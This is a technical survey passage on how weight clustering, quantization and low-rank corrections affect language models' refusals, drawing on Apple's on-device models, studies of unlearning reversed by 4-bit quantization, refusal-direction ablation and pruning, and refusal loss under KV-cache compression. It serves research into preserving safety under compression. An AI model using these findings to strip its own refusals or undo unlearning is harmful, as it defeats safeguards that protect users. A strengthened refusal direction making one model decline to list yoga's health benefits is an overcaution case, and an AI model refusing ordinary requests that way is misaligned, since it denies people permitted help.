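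The plain correction has one advantage for safety, which is that a sample without harmful requests cannot bias it. A trained correction could improve or harm safety more than the other corrections, because its training text may include refusals or teach the model to answer everything. Anyone who receives a compressed model with an adapter therefore has reason to ask what text its developer used.

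### Apple's clustered models

Apple shipped a related combination to iPhone users in 2024. Its on-device model had about three billion weights. Apple (2024) compressed most of the model's matrices by "palettization", which is K-means on single weights. Every 16 rows or columns shared a table of 16 values, so each weight needed a 4-bit label. Some layers used 2-bit labels, bringing the average to 3.7 bits per weight. This is a much gentler form of clustering than merging whole channels.

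Apple then trained "accuracy-recovery adapters" on about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 0.15% of the base model's training. The standard adapter had rank 16. It adds about 0.17 bits per weight to a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, compared with 1 bit for a rank-128 correction in SWSC.

Apple tested the compressed model with and without the adapter on three benchmarks. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those on length or format. AlpacaEval scores general answers against those of another model, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The scores below are percentages of the uncompressed model's score.

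| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 bits, no adapter | 97.9 | 87.3 | 91.3 |
| 3.7 bits, with adapter | 100.6 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| 3.5 bits, no adapter | 98.4 | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| 3.5 bits, with adapter | 98.8 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

The adapters clearly helped but did not recover all of the lost accuracy. In an overview article, Apple (2024) wrote that the 3.7-bit model was as accurate as the uncompressed one, although two of these three scores were 4 to 5% lower. At 3.5 bits, the model kept 98.4% of its IFEval score but lost almost a quarter of its AlpacaEval score, so testing with IFEval alone would have missed most of the damage.

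None of these benchmarks measures refusals. Apple ran a separate safety test with over a thousand adversarial prompts, and human graders found violations in 7.5% of the on-device model's answers. The technical report does not give the model's precision in that test, but according to a footnote in the overview, Apple evaluated its models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The 7.5% therefore almost certainly describes the uncompressed model rather than the compressed one that ran on phones.

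Apple's summarization feature may provide the closest public result to a safety test of clustered weights with a low-rank correction. Apple trained a further adapter for the feature on top of the palettized model, starting from the accuracy-recovery adapter. It reported that this adapter did not amplify sensitive content in over 99% of targeted adversarial examples. The result is very narrow, because the task was summarizing rather than declining requests. Apple did not report the number of examples. It also gave no score for the uncompressed model, so the result cannot show whether compression increased the failure rate.

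The training data is more encouraging. Apple trained the recovery adapters on the same pre-training and post-training data as the model, and over 10% of the post-training data was adversarial or concerned safety or sensitive topics. The adapters' training therefore probably included examples of safe behaviour, unlike that of a correction fitted to ordinary web text. Apple also ran separate guardrail models on inputs and outputs, so the safety of its products did not depend on the compressed model alone.

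A trained correction can also change how the model behaves. Apple's on-device model tended to obey instructions inside the text it was supposed to summarize, such as a question in an email, so Apple added examples of such text to the summarization adapter's training data. Each feature had its own adapter on the same compressed base, so a safety result for one feature does not carry over to another.

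In 2025 Apple stopped using K-means for its on-device model. The new model uses uniform quantization, with 2 bits per weight and four evenly spaced levels (Apple, 2025). Apple simulated the rounding during training so that the weights could adapt to it, then added low-rank adapters to recover more quality.

For its larger server model, Apple used a compression format designed for images in computer graphics. It stores each block of 36 weights in 128 bits, which Apple reported as 3.56 bits per weight. But each block also needs a separate 16-bit number for its minimum, which brings the total to 4 bits per weight.

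Apple also changed the order of the correction on the server. It moved the strongest directions of the weight matrix into the adapter, compressed what was left, and then trained the adapter. SWSC compresses the whole matrix and then restores the strongest directions of the error. Apple's order avoids compressing the matrix's strongest directions, but it still compresses the weak ones.

Apple published two scores for each model before and after all these steps. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

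| Model | Bits per weight, as reported | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| On-device, compressed | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, compressed | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

Apple also used the compressed on-device model in some of its human comparisons of general answers. It described testing safety through human evaluation, automatic grading and attempts by testers to provoke harmful output. It published no safety scores and did not state whether the models in these safety tests were compressed. Apple tested individual features before releasing them, so it may well have unpublished results for the compressed versions.

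Apple disclosed less about its compression in 2026. In June it announced a third generation of models, five in all, built in collaboration with Google, and reported that training with simulated quantization had compressed them "substantially while maintaining high accuracy". The announcement does not mention bits per weight, recovery adapters or safety scores. Apple promised further evaluations in a technical report later that summer. In October, Simon still had to study the larger on-device model from the outside, by measuring its memory use, disk reads and power consumption (*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, 2026).

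Apple's experience is good evidence that a small trained adapter can recover much of the ordinary capability lost to clustering at 3.5 to 3.7 bits. It provides almost no evidence about refusals, even though Apple had both versions of the model and a suitable set of prompts.

### When a correction no longer helps

A correction can only repair a model that still partly works. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways compressed models fail. In signal degradation, the model still computes its answer in the usual way, but errors build up and make the result less precise. In computation collapse, important components stop working and the information disappears in the early layers.

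The researchers used uniform quantization, mainly GPTQ, at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. They studied Llama-3.1-8B in most detail and checked their findings on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The main task was to complete factual sentences such as "The capital of [X] is". Of the 7,777 facts that the uncompressed Llama model completed correctly, the 4-bit model got 2,116 (27%) wrong. In the other three models the loss was about 12%.

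When the 4-bit model was wrong, the correct answer was usually still among its top few candidates. In the 2-bit model, the correct answer fell to a rank in the thousands, accuracy dropped to zero, and the output tended to be common words such as "the". When the researchers copied activations from the uncompressed model into the early layers of the 4-bit model, at the last word of the subject, they often recovered the correct answer. Copying activations did not restore the 2-bit model's answers, which suggests that its later layers could not use correct information even when they received it.

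The feed-forward layers, which help the model recall facts, showed the same contrast between 4 and 2 bits. Their output had a similarity to the original of about 0.8 at 4 bits and close to zero at 2 bits, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. At 2 bits, more than 30% of the signals that switch neurons on or off had the wrong sign, and the most active 1% of neurons hardly overlapped with those of the original model.

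Another of their measurements is less convincing. They found that the 2-bit errors in the activations lined up closely with the model's main directions (about 0.8, against 0.3 at 4 bits), and concluded that the error directly interferes with the model's main features. But this error is the compressed activations minus the original ones. If the compressed activations are nearly unrelated to the originals, the difference will contain the original signal with its sign reversed. Some of this alignment therefore results from the collapse and does not explain it.

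Compressing a few layers is enough to cause the collapse. When Zhou and colleagues compressed only the first layer of Llama to 2 bits and left the other 31 at full precision, accuracy on the facts that had survived 4-bit compression fell from 100% to 65%. It fell to 42% with two compressed layers and to 2.5% with six.

Repairs worked well for signal degradation. For Llama and Mistral, the researchers kept the first two layers at 8 bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight. For Qwen and Gemma, they protected sensitive weights throughout the model. They then amplified the output of the layer with the most confident prediction. The table shows accuracy on the facts that each 4-bit model had lost.

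| Model | No repair | Sensitive weights protected | Protected and amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 67.91% | 75.19% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 66.86% | 81.26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 40.24% | 79.88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 33.85% | 64.08% |

The starting score of zero exaggerates these gains, because the researchers selected the facts that the 4-bit GPTQ model got wrong. Almost any change to the model would recover some of them. AWQ at 4 bits answered 28% of the Llama set correctly without any repair, though 68% is still well above that.

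At 2 bits, the researchers tried the same protection and also EoRA, the activation-weighted low-rank correction, and reported that neither fixed the collapse. They concluded that such a model needs further training. They gave no scores for EoRA and did not state its rank, so a much higher rank might still help. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a correction can rescue every clustered model.

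The number of bits alone does not decide which failure occurs, as Zhou and colleagues also stress. Codebook methods keep perplexity low at 2 bits, where GPTQ fails. Nor does avoiding collapse make a model usable. The researchers classed 3-bit Llama as a case of signal degradation, yet it had lost most of its ability to solve mathematics problems:

| Bits per weight | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.42% | 56.79% |
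| 4 | 61.44% | 51.33% |
| 3 | 49.11% | 10.16% |
| 2 | 24.18% | 0.99% |

Random guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so the 2-bit model had nothing left on either test.

The result most relevant to SWSC comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compressed different types of matrix separately to 2 bits in Llama and tested the 2,116 facts that the full 4-bit model had lost. Accuracy was 49% with only the query and key matrices compressed and 21% with only the value matrices compressed, which supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to leave the value matrices alone. But accuracy was only 4 to 5% with either of two groups of feed-forward matrices compressed, and zero with both compressed. SWSC has so far been tested only on the query and key matrices, which tolerate compression best. Extending it to the feed-forward layers could cause a collapse that its correction cannot repair.

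Before using more storage for a higher-rank correction, an engineer can check whether it is likely to restore the model's refusals. Zhou and colleagues did not test refusals, but their method can be used for this. The engineer gives the original and compressed models the same harmful requests and compares the probabilities of the words that begin the original's refusals. If those words have dropped from most probable to third most probable in the compressed model, a better correction may restore them. If they now rank in the thousands and the layer outputs no longer resemble the original's, the model needs more clusters, a different method or retraining.

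## How a small but safety-critical direction gets lost

A low-rank correction restores the largest errors first, but preserving a behaviour such as refusal may depend on correcting a small one. The model could then lose the behaviour even though almost all of the weight matrix is preserved. No one appears to have measured this in clustered models. The argument is based on arithmetic and on experiments with uniform quantization, in which rounding sometimes undid a model's late training.

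### A four-channel example

As an example, a small matrix has three inputs and four output channels. K-means with two clusters merges channel 1 with channel 2, and channel 3 with channel 4.

| Channel | Original | Clustered | With a rank-1 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, −1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (−4, 0, 0.2) | (−4, 0, 0) | (−4, 0, 0) |
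| 4 | (−4, 0, −0.2) | (−4, 0, 0) | (−4, 0, 0) |

Averaging cancels the second and third weights of every channel, so the compression error has two parts, one in each of those coordinates. The part in the second coordinate has a singular value of about 1.41, and the part in the third has a singular value of about 0.28. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-1 correction restores the larger part and omits the smaller one.

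The squared weights of the original matrix add up to 66.08, and the corrected matrix loses only 0.08 of that, or about 0.1%. But the input (0, 0, 10), which used to produce outputs of 2 and −2 in channels 3 and 4, now produces 0 in both. If a later layer triggers a refusal when channel 3 exceeds channel 4 by more than 3, this input no longer triggers it.

Ordinary tests may not show any damage. For every input whose third coordinate is zero, the corrected matrix gives the same outputs as the original. If this coordinate is nonzero only for harmful requests, perplexity on Wikipedia articles does not change.

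A third cluster would not help either. K-means minimises squared error, so it would use the extra cluster to separate channels 1 and 2, which differ more than channels 3 and 4. Adding clusters or rank restores large differences before small ones. In this example, a rank-2 correction or a fourth cluster would restore everything, but a real matrix has thousands of directions and the budget is far too small to restore them all.

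The example assumes that the weights carrying the signal are small, that the activation they multiply is large, that the signal is a difference between two channels in the same cluster, and that nothing else in the model carries the same signal. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since a real model may detect harmful requests in several layers at once. Only measurements of where safety behaviour is located in the model can settle that.

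### How calibration data changes the choice

An activation-weighted correction ranks errors by their effect on calibration data, so it could rescue the third coordinate. Whether it does depends on how often that coordinate is active. Suppose the second input coordinate has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The third equals 10 in a fraction p of the samples and zero in the rest, and the two are uncorrelated. The average squared errors in the outputs are then:

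second coordinate: 2 × 1² × 1 = 2

third coordinate: 2 × 0.2² × 10² × p = 8p

A rank-1 correction restores only the direction with the larger weighted error. The rare direction's error has weight 8p, where p is the fraction of samples in which the third coordinate is active, and the other direction's error has weight 2. The correction therefore keeps the rare direction only when p exceeds one quarter. If p is 1%, the rare direction's error has weight 0.08, which is 25 times smaller than the other.

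Adding a few harmful requests to the calibration text would therefore not be enough here. The samples in this calculation are tokens, and the coordinate may be active in only some of a harmful request's tokens. If it is active in half of them, harmful requests would have to make up more than half of the calibration text. An engineer could also give the rare samples extra weight, but at p = 1%, each would have to weigh more than 33 times as much as an ordinary sample.

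The threshold depends strongly on the activation because the error grows with the activation's square. With an activation of 50 instead of 10, the third coordinate has a weight of 200p and is preserved once p exceeds 1%. Calibration weighting therefore protects rare directions with very strong activations but not those with moderate ones.

### Small changes spread over many weights

A direction can also be small because safety training moved each weight only slightly. Suppose compression rounds weights to levels spaced h apart, and training shifted each of n weights by d, which is much less than h. If the inputs have size 1 and signs that make the shifts add up, the shifts together change the output by nd.

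Rounding adds an error of between −h/2 and h/2 to each weight. If these errors are uniform and independent, each has a variance of h²/12, and their sum has a standard deviation of h√(n/12). The ratio of signal to noise is:

nd ÷ h√(n/12) = (d/h) · √(12n)

If each weight shifts by one hundredth of the distance between levels, the ratio of the change to the rounding noise is 2.2 when n = 4,096 weights change and 0.35 when n = 100, so only the first change stands out from the noise. At the same shift per weight, a change spread over many weights therefore survives rounding better than one concentrated in a few.

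A shift this small survives rounding because about 1 in 100 weights lies close enough to a boundary to cross it, and each of those moves by the full distance h. The rest round to the same level as before. With 4,096 weights, about 41 cross, and together they change the output by 41h, which is the same as nd.

If the total effect is fixed instead, concentrated changes survive better. To produce an effect of 41h with only 100 weights, training would have to shift each weight by 0.41h, which would raise the ratio from 2.2 to 14. If the sum of the squared shifts is fixed, the ratio is the same for every n. Whether spread-out or concentrated training is more robust therefore depends on which of these quantities is held constant.

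The estimate is rough for other reasons too. It counts only the noise from the weights that changed, while a real input activates many other weights, whose rounding errors add more noise. Clustering also breaks the estimate's assumptions of evenly spaced levels and independent errors, because k-means spaces its levels unevenly and channels that share a centroid have related errors.

### Unlearning undone by quantization

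Researchers can use machine unlearning to test whether compression erases small changes made late in training. Unlearning trains a finished model to forget certain text, such as a copyrighted novel, while keeping its other abilities. Like refusal training, it makes the model withhold something it could previously produce.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on two models with about seven billion weights each. One had been trained on a set of BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods included a constraint to preserve knowledge the model should keep. The researchers then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits and measured how closely the model's text matched the original passages and the correct answers to questions about them.

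The table gives their results on the novels for one method, which reverses ordinary training on the text to forget while keeping the model's predictions on other text close to the original model's. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Version | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4 bits | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
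| Unlearned | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, 8 bits | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |

With both models quantized to 4 bits, the unlearned model scored about the same as the original on both sets of questions and came close to it on recitation. Knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident also came back. Random rounding errors would be very unlikely to raise all three scores towards the original model's, so this is good evidence that quantization reversed the unlearning.

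Across the four constrained methods, the average share of forgotten knowledge that the models retained rose from 21% to 83%. For the method in the table, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to about 89%, but the 89% is relative to what the original model could recite after the same quantization. Relative to the original at full precision, it is 76%. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave results similar to those of simple rounding, so their calibration data did not prevent the recovery.

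In another experiment, closer to refusals, the researchers trained a model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about certain famous people. Training lowered its score on these questions from 76.4 to 25.7, and quantization to 4 bits raised it to 47.3. With adversarial prompts, the score fell from 77.7 to 34.2, then rose to 66.9. Quantization undid about 43% of the training's effect on plain questions and 75% of its effect on adversarial ones. Before quantization, the trained model still scored 76.6 on fill-in-the-blank tests, so it had mostly learned to decline questions whose answers it still knew. Similarly, a model that refuses harmful requests has mostly learned to decline requests it could still answer.

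Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small training steps used in unlearning. Their learning rate, which sets the step size, was 0.00001, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. The unlearned weights therefore stay so close to the originals that many round to the same values. At 8 bits the rounding levels are 16 times closer together than at 4 bits, so more of the changes survive.

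This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues write that a change to a weight must exceed the distance between levels to have an effect, while *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for quantized models, sets the limit at half that distance. Neither rule is exact, because a tiny change can move a weight across a nearby rounding boundary. A change can also survive when most weights round to the same value as before. In the earlier estimate 99% of them did, but the individual shifts still added up. The changes made by unlearning may not add up as well.

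Larger training steps prevented the recovery but did other damage. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. The recitation score for the method in the table was then about 16 with or without quantization, but with another method, the model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero.

### Later studies of the same effect

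Later studies found the effect less consistently. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same six methods on the same two sets of text. With the method in the table, their model recited none of the novels before or after 4-bit quantization. Quantization lowered its score on questions about the novels from 34.6 to 23.6, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw a rise from 15.1 to 34.6. The two teams tuned the methods separately, which may explain part of the difference. The second team's model had forgotten little of the news articles even before quantization, with a recitation score of 49.0 compared with 56.9 for the original model.

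Abitante and colleagues still accept the explanation based on small steps, and they propose unlearning with low-rank adapters, which allow larger steps, then merging the adapters into the weights before rounding. Their results mainly show that this protects useful knowledge. With one method on the novels, the 4-bit score on material to keep was 58.1 with adapters and 50.2 without. The versions without adapters showed little recovery of the unlearned material, so the experiment could not show that adapters prevent recovery.

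The largest test is also reassuring. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used eight methods to make 150 unlearned versions of a Llama model with about one billion weights, then compressed them to 4 bits. They measured the share of an answer that each version could complete from memory, and scored the stability of that share under compression on a scale where 1 means no change. Versions that had kept most of their usefulness and appeared to have forgotten the text averaged 0.97, which corresponds to a change of about 6%. By the same formula, the jump from 13.0 to 75.6 in the table would score 0.29. A few versions could have changed much more than the average, but the result rules out a general return of forgotten knowledge in these models.

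Lee and colleagues point out that quantization can lower a model's memory score by making it write worse. A drop in recitation after compression is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

Other papers report varying amounts of recovery. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations to make it forget, reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports partial recovery of knowledge about the news articles, with the score rising from 19.4 to 28.8, compared with 54.3 for the original model at 4 bits. On the novels, the score for forgotten knowledge fell. *QUAIL* reports recovery of more than 80% in some settings. The outcome depends on the unlearning method and its settings, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

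Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, argue that concentrated changes survive rounding better than spread-out ones. Their method makes larger changes to a few selected layers, so the comparison at equal total effect is more relevant here than the estimate for equal shifts, which their claim appears to contradict. Their results support the claim only modestly. On a scale from 0 to 100, their method's recitation score rose from 12.4 at full precision to 24.4 at 4 bits. The score for Zhang and colleagues' method, which also targets selected parts, rose from 16.0 to 24.2. One method that updated the whole model rose from 42.4 to 59.4, slightly above the original model's full-precision score of 58.0. But another rose by only 2.8 points, from 40.4 to 43.2, less than either of the concentrated methods.

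### What carries over to clustering

These experiments all round single weights to fixed levels, so they apply best to clustering of single weights. The closest case is NF4, the 4-bit format that Lee and colleagues used. Its 16 levels are spaced unevenly to suit a bell-shaped distribution of weights, much as K-means centroids might be. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, also found no recovery after merging their unlearning adapters into the model and compressing it to NF4. This suggests that 4-bit clustering of single weights does not necessarily undo late training, although neither team tested K-means or refusals.

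Khan and Sohel found that rounding the adapters themselves can restore knowledge a model was trained to forget. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to forget answers about 40 fictitious authors. With one method, simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter weights raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2%, while accuracy on other questions hardly changed. Some low-rank correction methods, such as CALDERA, also store their thin matrices at low precision. If a trained correction carries part of the safety behaviour, rounding it could remove that part even though the main matrix is untouched.

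The claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless is much less convincing. At 8 bits, accuracy on the questions the models were meant to forget was zero for every method, including one that scored 63.6% before rounding. A harmless change would have left that model near 63.6%. The zeros more likely come from a fault in the 8-bit simulation or a broken model.

Channel clustering, by contrast, has no fixed levels. Each centroid is the average of its channels, so it moves when they do. If safety training changed all 16 channels in a cluster alike, the change survives in full. If it changed only one, the change shrinks to a sixteenth of its size, as an outlier does. If it moved eight channels up and eight down by the same amount, the changes cancel out, as in the four-channel example.

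Channel clustering is therefore unlikely to restore the earlier model exactly, although rounding can. Clustering keeps the changes that similar channels share and removes the differences between them. Those differences become part of the compression error, along with all the other errors, and the correction has room for only some of them. Refusal training may also leave larger changes than unlearning does, since ordinary fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates, and larger changes are more likely to be kept.

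An engineer who has the model from before its safety training can check this directly. Let D be the change that safety training made to a matrix, and let R be the error that remains after clustering and correction. Multiply each entry of R by the matching entry of D, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared entries of D:

share undone = Σ RᵢⱼDᵢⱼ ÷ Σ Dᵢⱼ²

The result is 1 if compression completely reversed the change and about 0 if the remaining error is unrelated to it. A value near 1 is a clear warning, but a value near 0 is less informative because the formula weights all directions equally and a refusal may depend on a small part of D. For most public models, D would also include the effects of training in skills such as following instructions.

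### When dropping small directions helps

Removing a small direction can also improve a model. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) removed components with small singular values from selected weight matrices of trained language models. This method, which they called LASER, often improved the models' performance significantly without further training or data.

The four-channel example is compatible with this. If the third input coordinate carried noise, its outputs of 2 and −2 would disturb the later layers, and losing them would improve the model. The singular values would be the same whether the coordinate carried noise or a useful signal, so we cannot tell from them whether the model needs a direction.

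For LASER, Sharma and colleagues chose which matrices to reduce, whereas a standard clustering correction leaves out the small components of the error in every compressed matrix, whether or not this helps. *Decomposed Trust* is closer to the standard correction. Its experiments reduced Llama 2 13B and Qwen 2.5 7B by keeping the strongest directions until their singular values made up a set share of the total, such as 70%, 50% or 30%. The reduced models had better resistance to adversarial inputs but weaker fairness and privacy in conversation, which suggests that the discarded directions contained both noise and information that the models used.

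An engineer can test whether the dropped directions matter in a particular clustered model by adding the next few components of the error back to the correction and repeating the refusal test. If refusals return while perplexity stays the same, the model had lost a direction that was small in the weights but important for safety.

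## Where safety behaviour sits in the weights and how compression damages it

In many chat models, refusals depend on a small part of the activations and weights, so a compression error that hardly affects other behaviour can weaken them. The size of that part varies between models. Even when compression leaves the refusal direction almost unchanged, the model may still refuse less often. These measurements come from quantized and pruned models, and no one appears to have repeated them on a model with clustered channels.

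### Early evidence that refusal is concentrated

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

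They calculated this at many layers and token positions and kept the direction with the most influence on refusals. Suppressing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

A direction in the activations does not show which weights produce it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusals but hardly at all for ordinary answers, and found that these made up about 3% of the total. They also searched the ranks of each matrix (the separate directions in which it produces output) and found that about 2.5% were critical for safety. Removing these regions raised the attack success rate from zero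 to over 90%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

In a matrix with 4,096 ranks, 2.5% is about 102. A rank-128 correction could cover that many, but it restores the largest parts of the compression error, which may not be the parts that refusals depend on. Weighting the correction by activations on ordinary text would probably not help, because Wei and colleagues looked specifically for ranks that contribute little to ordinary answers.

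### Later evidence for several directions

More recent studies have found that the single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for any two kinds typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind. The researchers concluded that refusals share a core of internal features and that other features shape how the model words them.

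*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found a dominant direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals caused by missing knowledge. What the researchers learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. A compressed model that still refuses questions it lacks the knowledge to answer may therefore have lost some of its safety refusals.

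Models also appear to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found a different direction for each. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

In some models no single direction is enough. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, intervening on the direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers.

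*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for the components that turn recognition into refusal, covering safety refusals and political censorship in nine models from six developers. In each model, Frank found a trigger in the form of an attention head (a part of a layer that passes information between tokens). In the three models examined most closely, later heads amplified the trigger's signal. The trigger in Qwen3-8B supplied less than 1% of the refusal signal at the output, but disabling it weakened five of six later heads by 5 to 26%. A compression method that ranks weights by their direct contribution to the output would give such a head low priority.

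However, refusal does not depend on the trigger alone. Replacing the trigger's activation with one from a harmless prompt reduced Qwen3-8B's refusal signal by only 1.1%. Larger models tended to depend less on any one head. The most influential head had 17 times less effect in the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 than in the 3.8-billion-weight version, although two sizes of Qwen3 differed by a factor of only 1.3.

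Training probably affects how concentrated refusal is. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction of a small OLMo-2 model to training on the first token of its refusals. When the training examples opened the same way, refusal was concentrated in a few directions. Varied openings could spread it over more directions and make it harder to disable. Two models of the same size may therefore lose different numbers of refusals under the same clustering.

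### Refusals lost from a compressed cache

The most detailed measurements of how compression damages refusals come from a study that compressed activations and left the weights unchanged. Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information the token contributes to them. Software stores both in the key-value cache so that the model does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and operators often round its numbers to save memory.

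*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts and measured the share of each model's original refusals that became compliant answers. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, while its perplexity rose only 3%. Clustering single weights raised perplexity more than that, by 5%, in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

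Perplexity could also overstate the damage to refusals. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache, although its perplexity had risen to 31. Perplexity was a clear warning sign for Qwen-2.5-7B, where it reached 1,803 times the original at 6 bits and the model lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits. The number of bits was no better a predictor, since Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

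Xu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to outlier channels. In this study, a channel is one position in the key or value list, and an outlier channel is one whose numbers vary far more than those in other channels. Suppose all channels share 15 levels, spaced 1 apart from −7 to 7 to cover an outlier. Every number in a channel that varies only between −0.4 and 0.4 then rounds to zero. If refusals depend on that channel, the model loses the information it needs to make them.

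Giving each channel its own scale prevents this, so the researchers used it as a diagnostic. At the most sensitive layer, they compared the refusals lost with a scale for each channel and with one shared scale:

reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales ÷ refusals lost with a shared scale)

In Mistral-7B the loss fell from 34.2% to 7.9%, a reduction of 77%. A large reduction suggests that refusals depend on small channels, which the shared scale represented poorly because of the outliers. A small reduction suggests that refusals depend on the outlier channels, which the shared scale represents well.

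The researchers also counted the layers in which compression did noticeable damage. From these two measurements they distinguished three ways in which refusals fail:

| What goes wrong | Example | Repair | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers drown out small channels that refusals need | Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% | About 3% |
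| Refusals depend partly on the outlier channels | Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | First two layers kept at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Damage builds up over many layers | Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers kept at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |

These repairs required no training, and the whole procedure took about 35 minutes of processor time per model. But in Mistral-7B, separate scales for groups of channels only halved the loss, from 15.2% to 7.3%.

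The losses are well documented, and human raters agreed with the automatic classifier on 94% of a sample of answers. The theory explaining the losses is less secure. Xu and colleagues state that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the activations as a whole. This follows from their formula if the safety directions carry between a thousandth and a hundredth of the average signal energy per dimension, but they assumed that range because it fits the results.

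They also report that the diagnostic predicted the right kind of repair for every model. But for Yi-1.5-9B, their rule calls for using group scales and keeping some layers at 16 bits, and they used only group scales. The diagnostic is a good way to choose which repair to try first, but the repaired model still needs a refusal test.

### What the cache results suggest for channel clustering

Channel clustering changes the weights, so its errors are fixed before the model processes any text, whereas cache errors depend on the prompt. Both kinds of error can still damage the same signals, because the key matrix produces the keys in the cache.

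SWSC compresses the query and key matrices but not the value matrices, which makes sense for perplexity and factual recall. But in eight of the nine models that Xu and colleagues studied most closely, compressing only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage to refusals. Rounding errors were much larger in keys than in values, which may partly explain this, so the result does not prove that key matrices are the wrong ones to cluster. It does mean that a small rise in perplexity is weak evidence that SWSC preserved refusals.

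K-means can also neglect small channels, as in the four-channel example, because channels with small weights lie close together and often share a cluster.

An engineer could reduce this risk by storing each channel's original length separately and scaling all channels to the same length before clustering. For channels of 4,096 weights, a 16-bit length adds only 0.004 bits per weight. This would resemble giving each channel its own scale in the cache, but apparently no one has tested whether it preserves refusals.

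In the study, rotating the keys and values to spread outliers before rounding to 2 bits did not always protect refusals. It cut Gemma-2-9B's loss of refusals from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen-2.5-7B's from 80.2% to 92.4%. These results are relevant to codebook methods such as QuIP#, which use a similar transform to spread outliers across a matrix. Xu and colleagues expect their diagnostic to work for vector quantization but did not test it.

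Cache compression can also add to the damage from clustering. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, one 8-bit cache format made Qwen-2.5-7B lose 30.3% of its refusals even though its weights were uncompressed. A clustered model that will run with a compressed cache should therefore be tested with that cache.

### The refusal direction after compression

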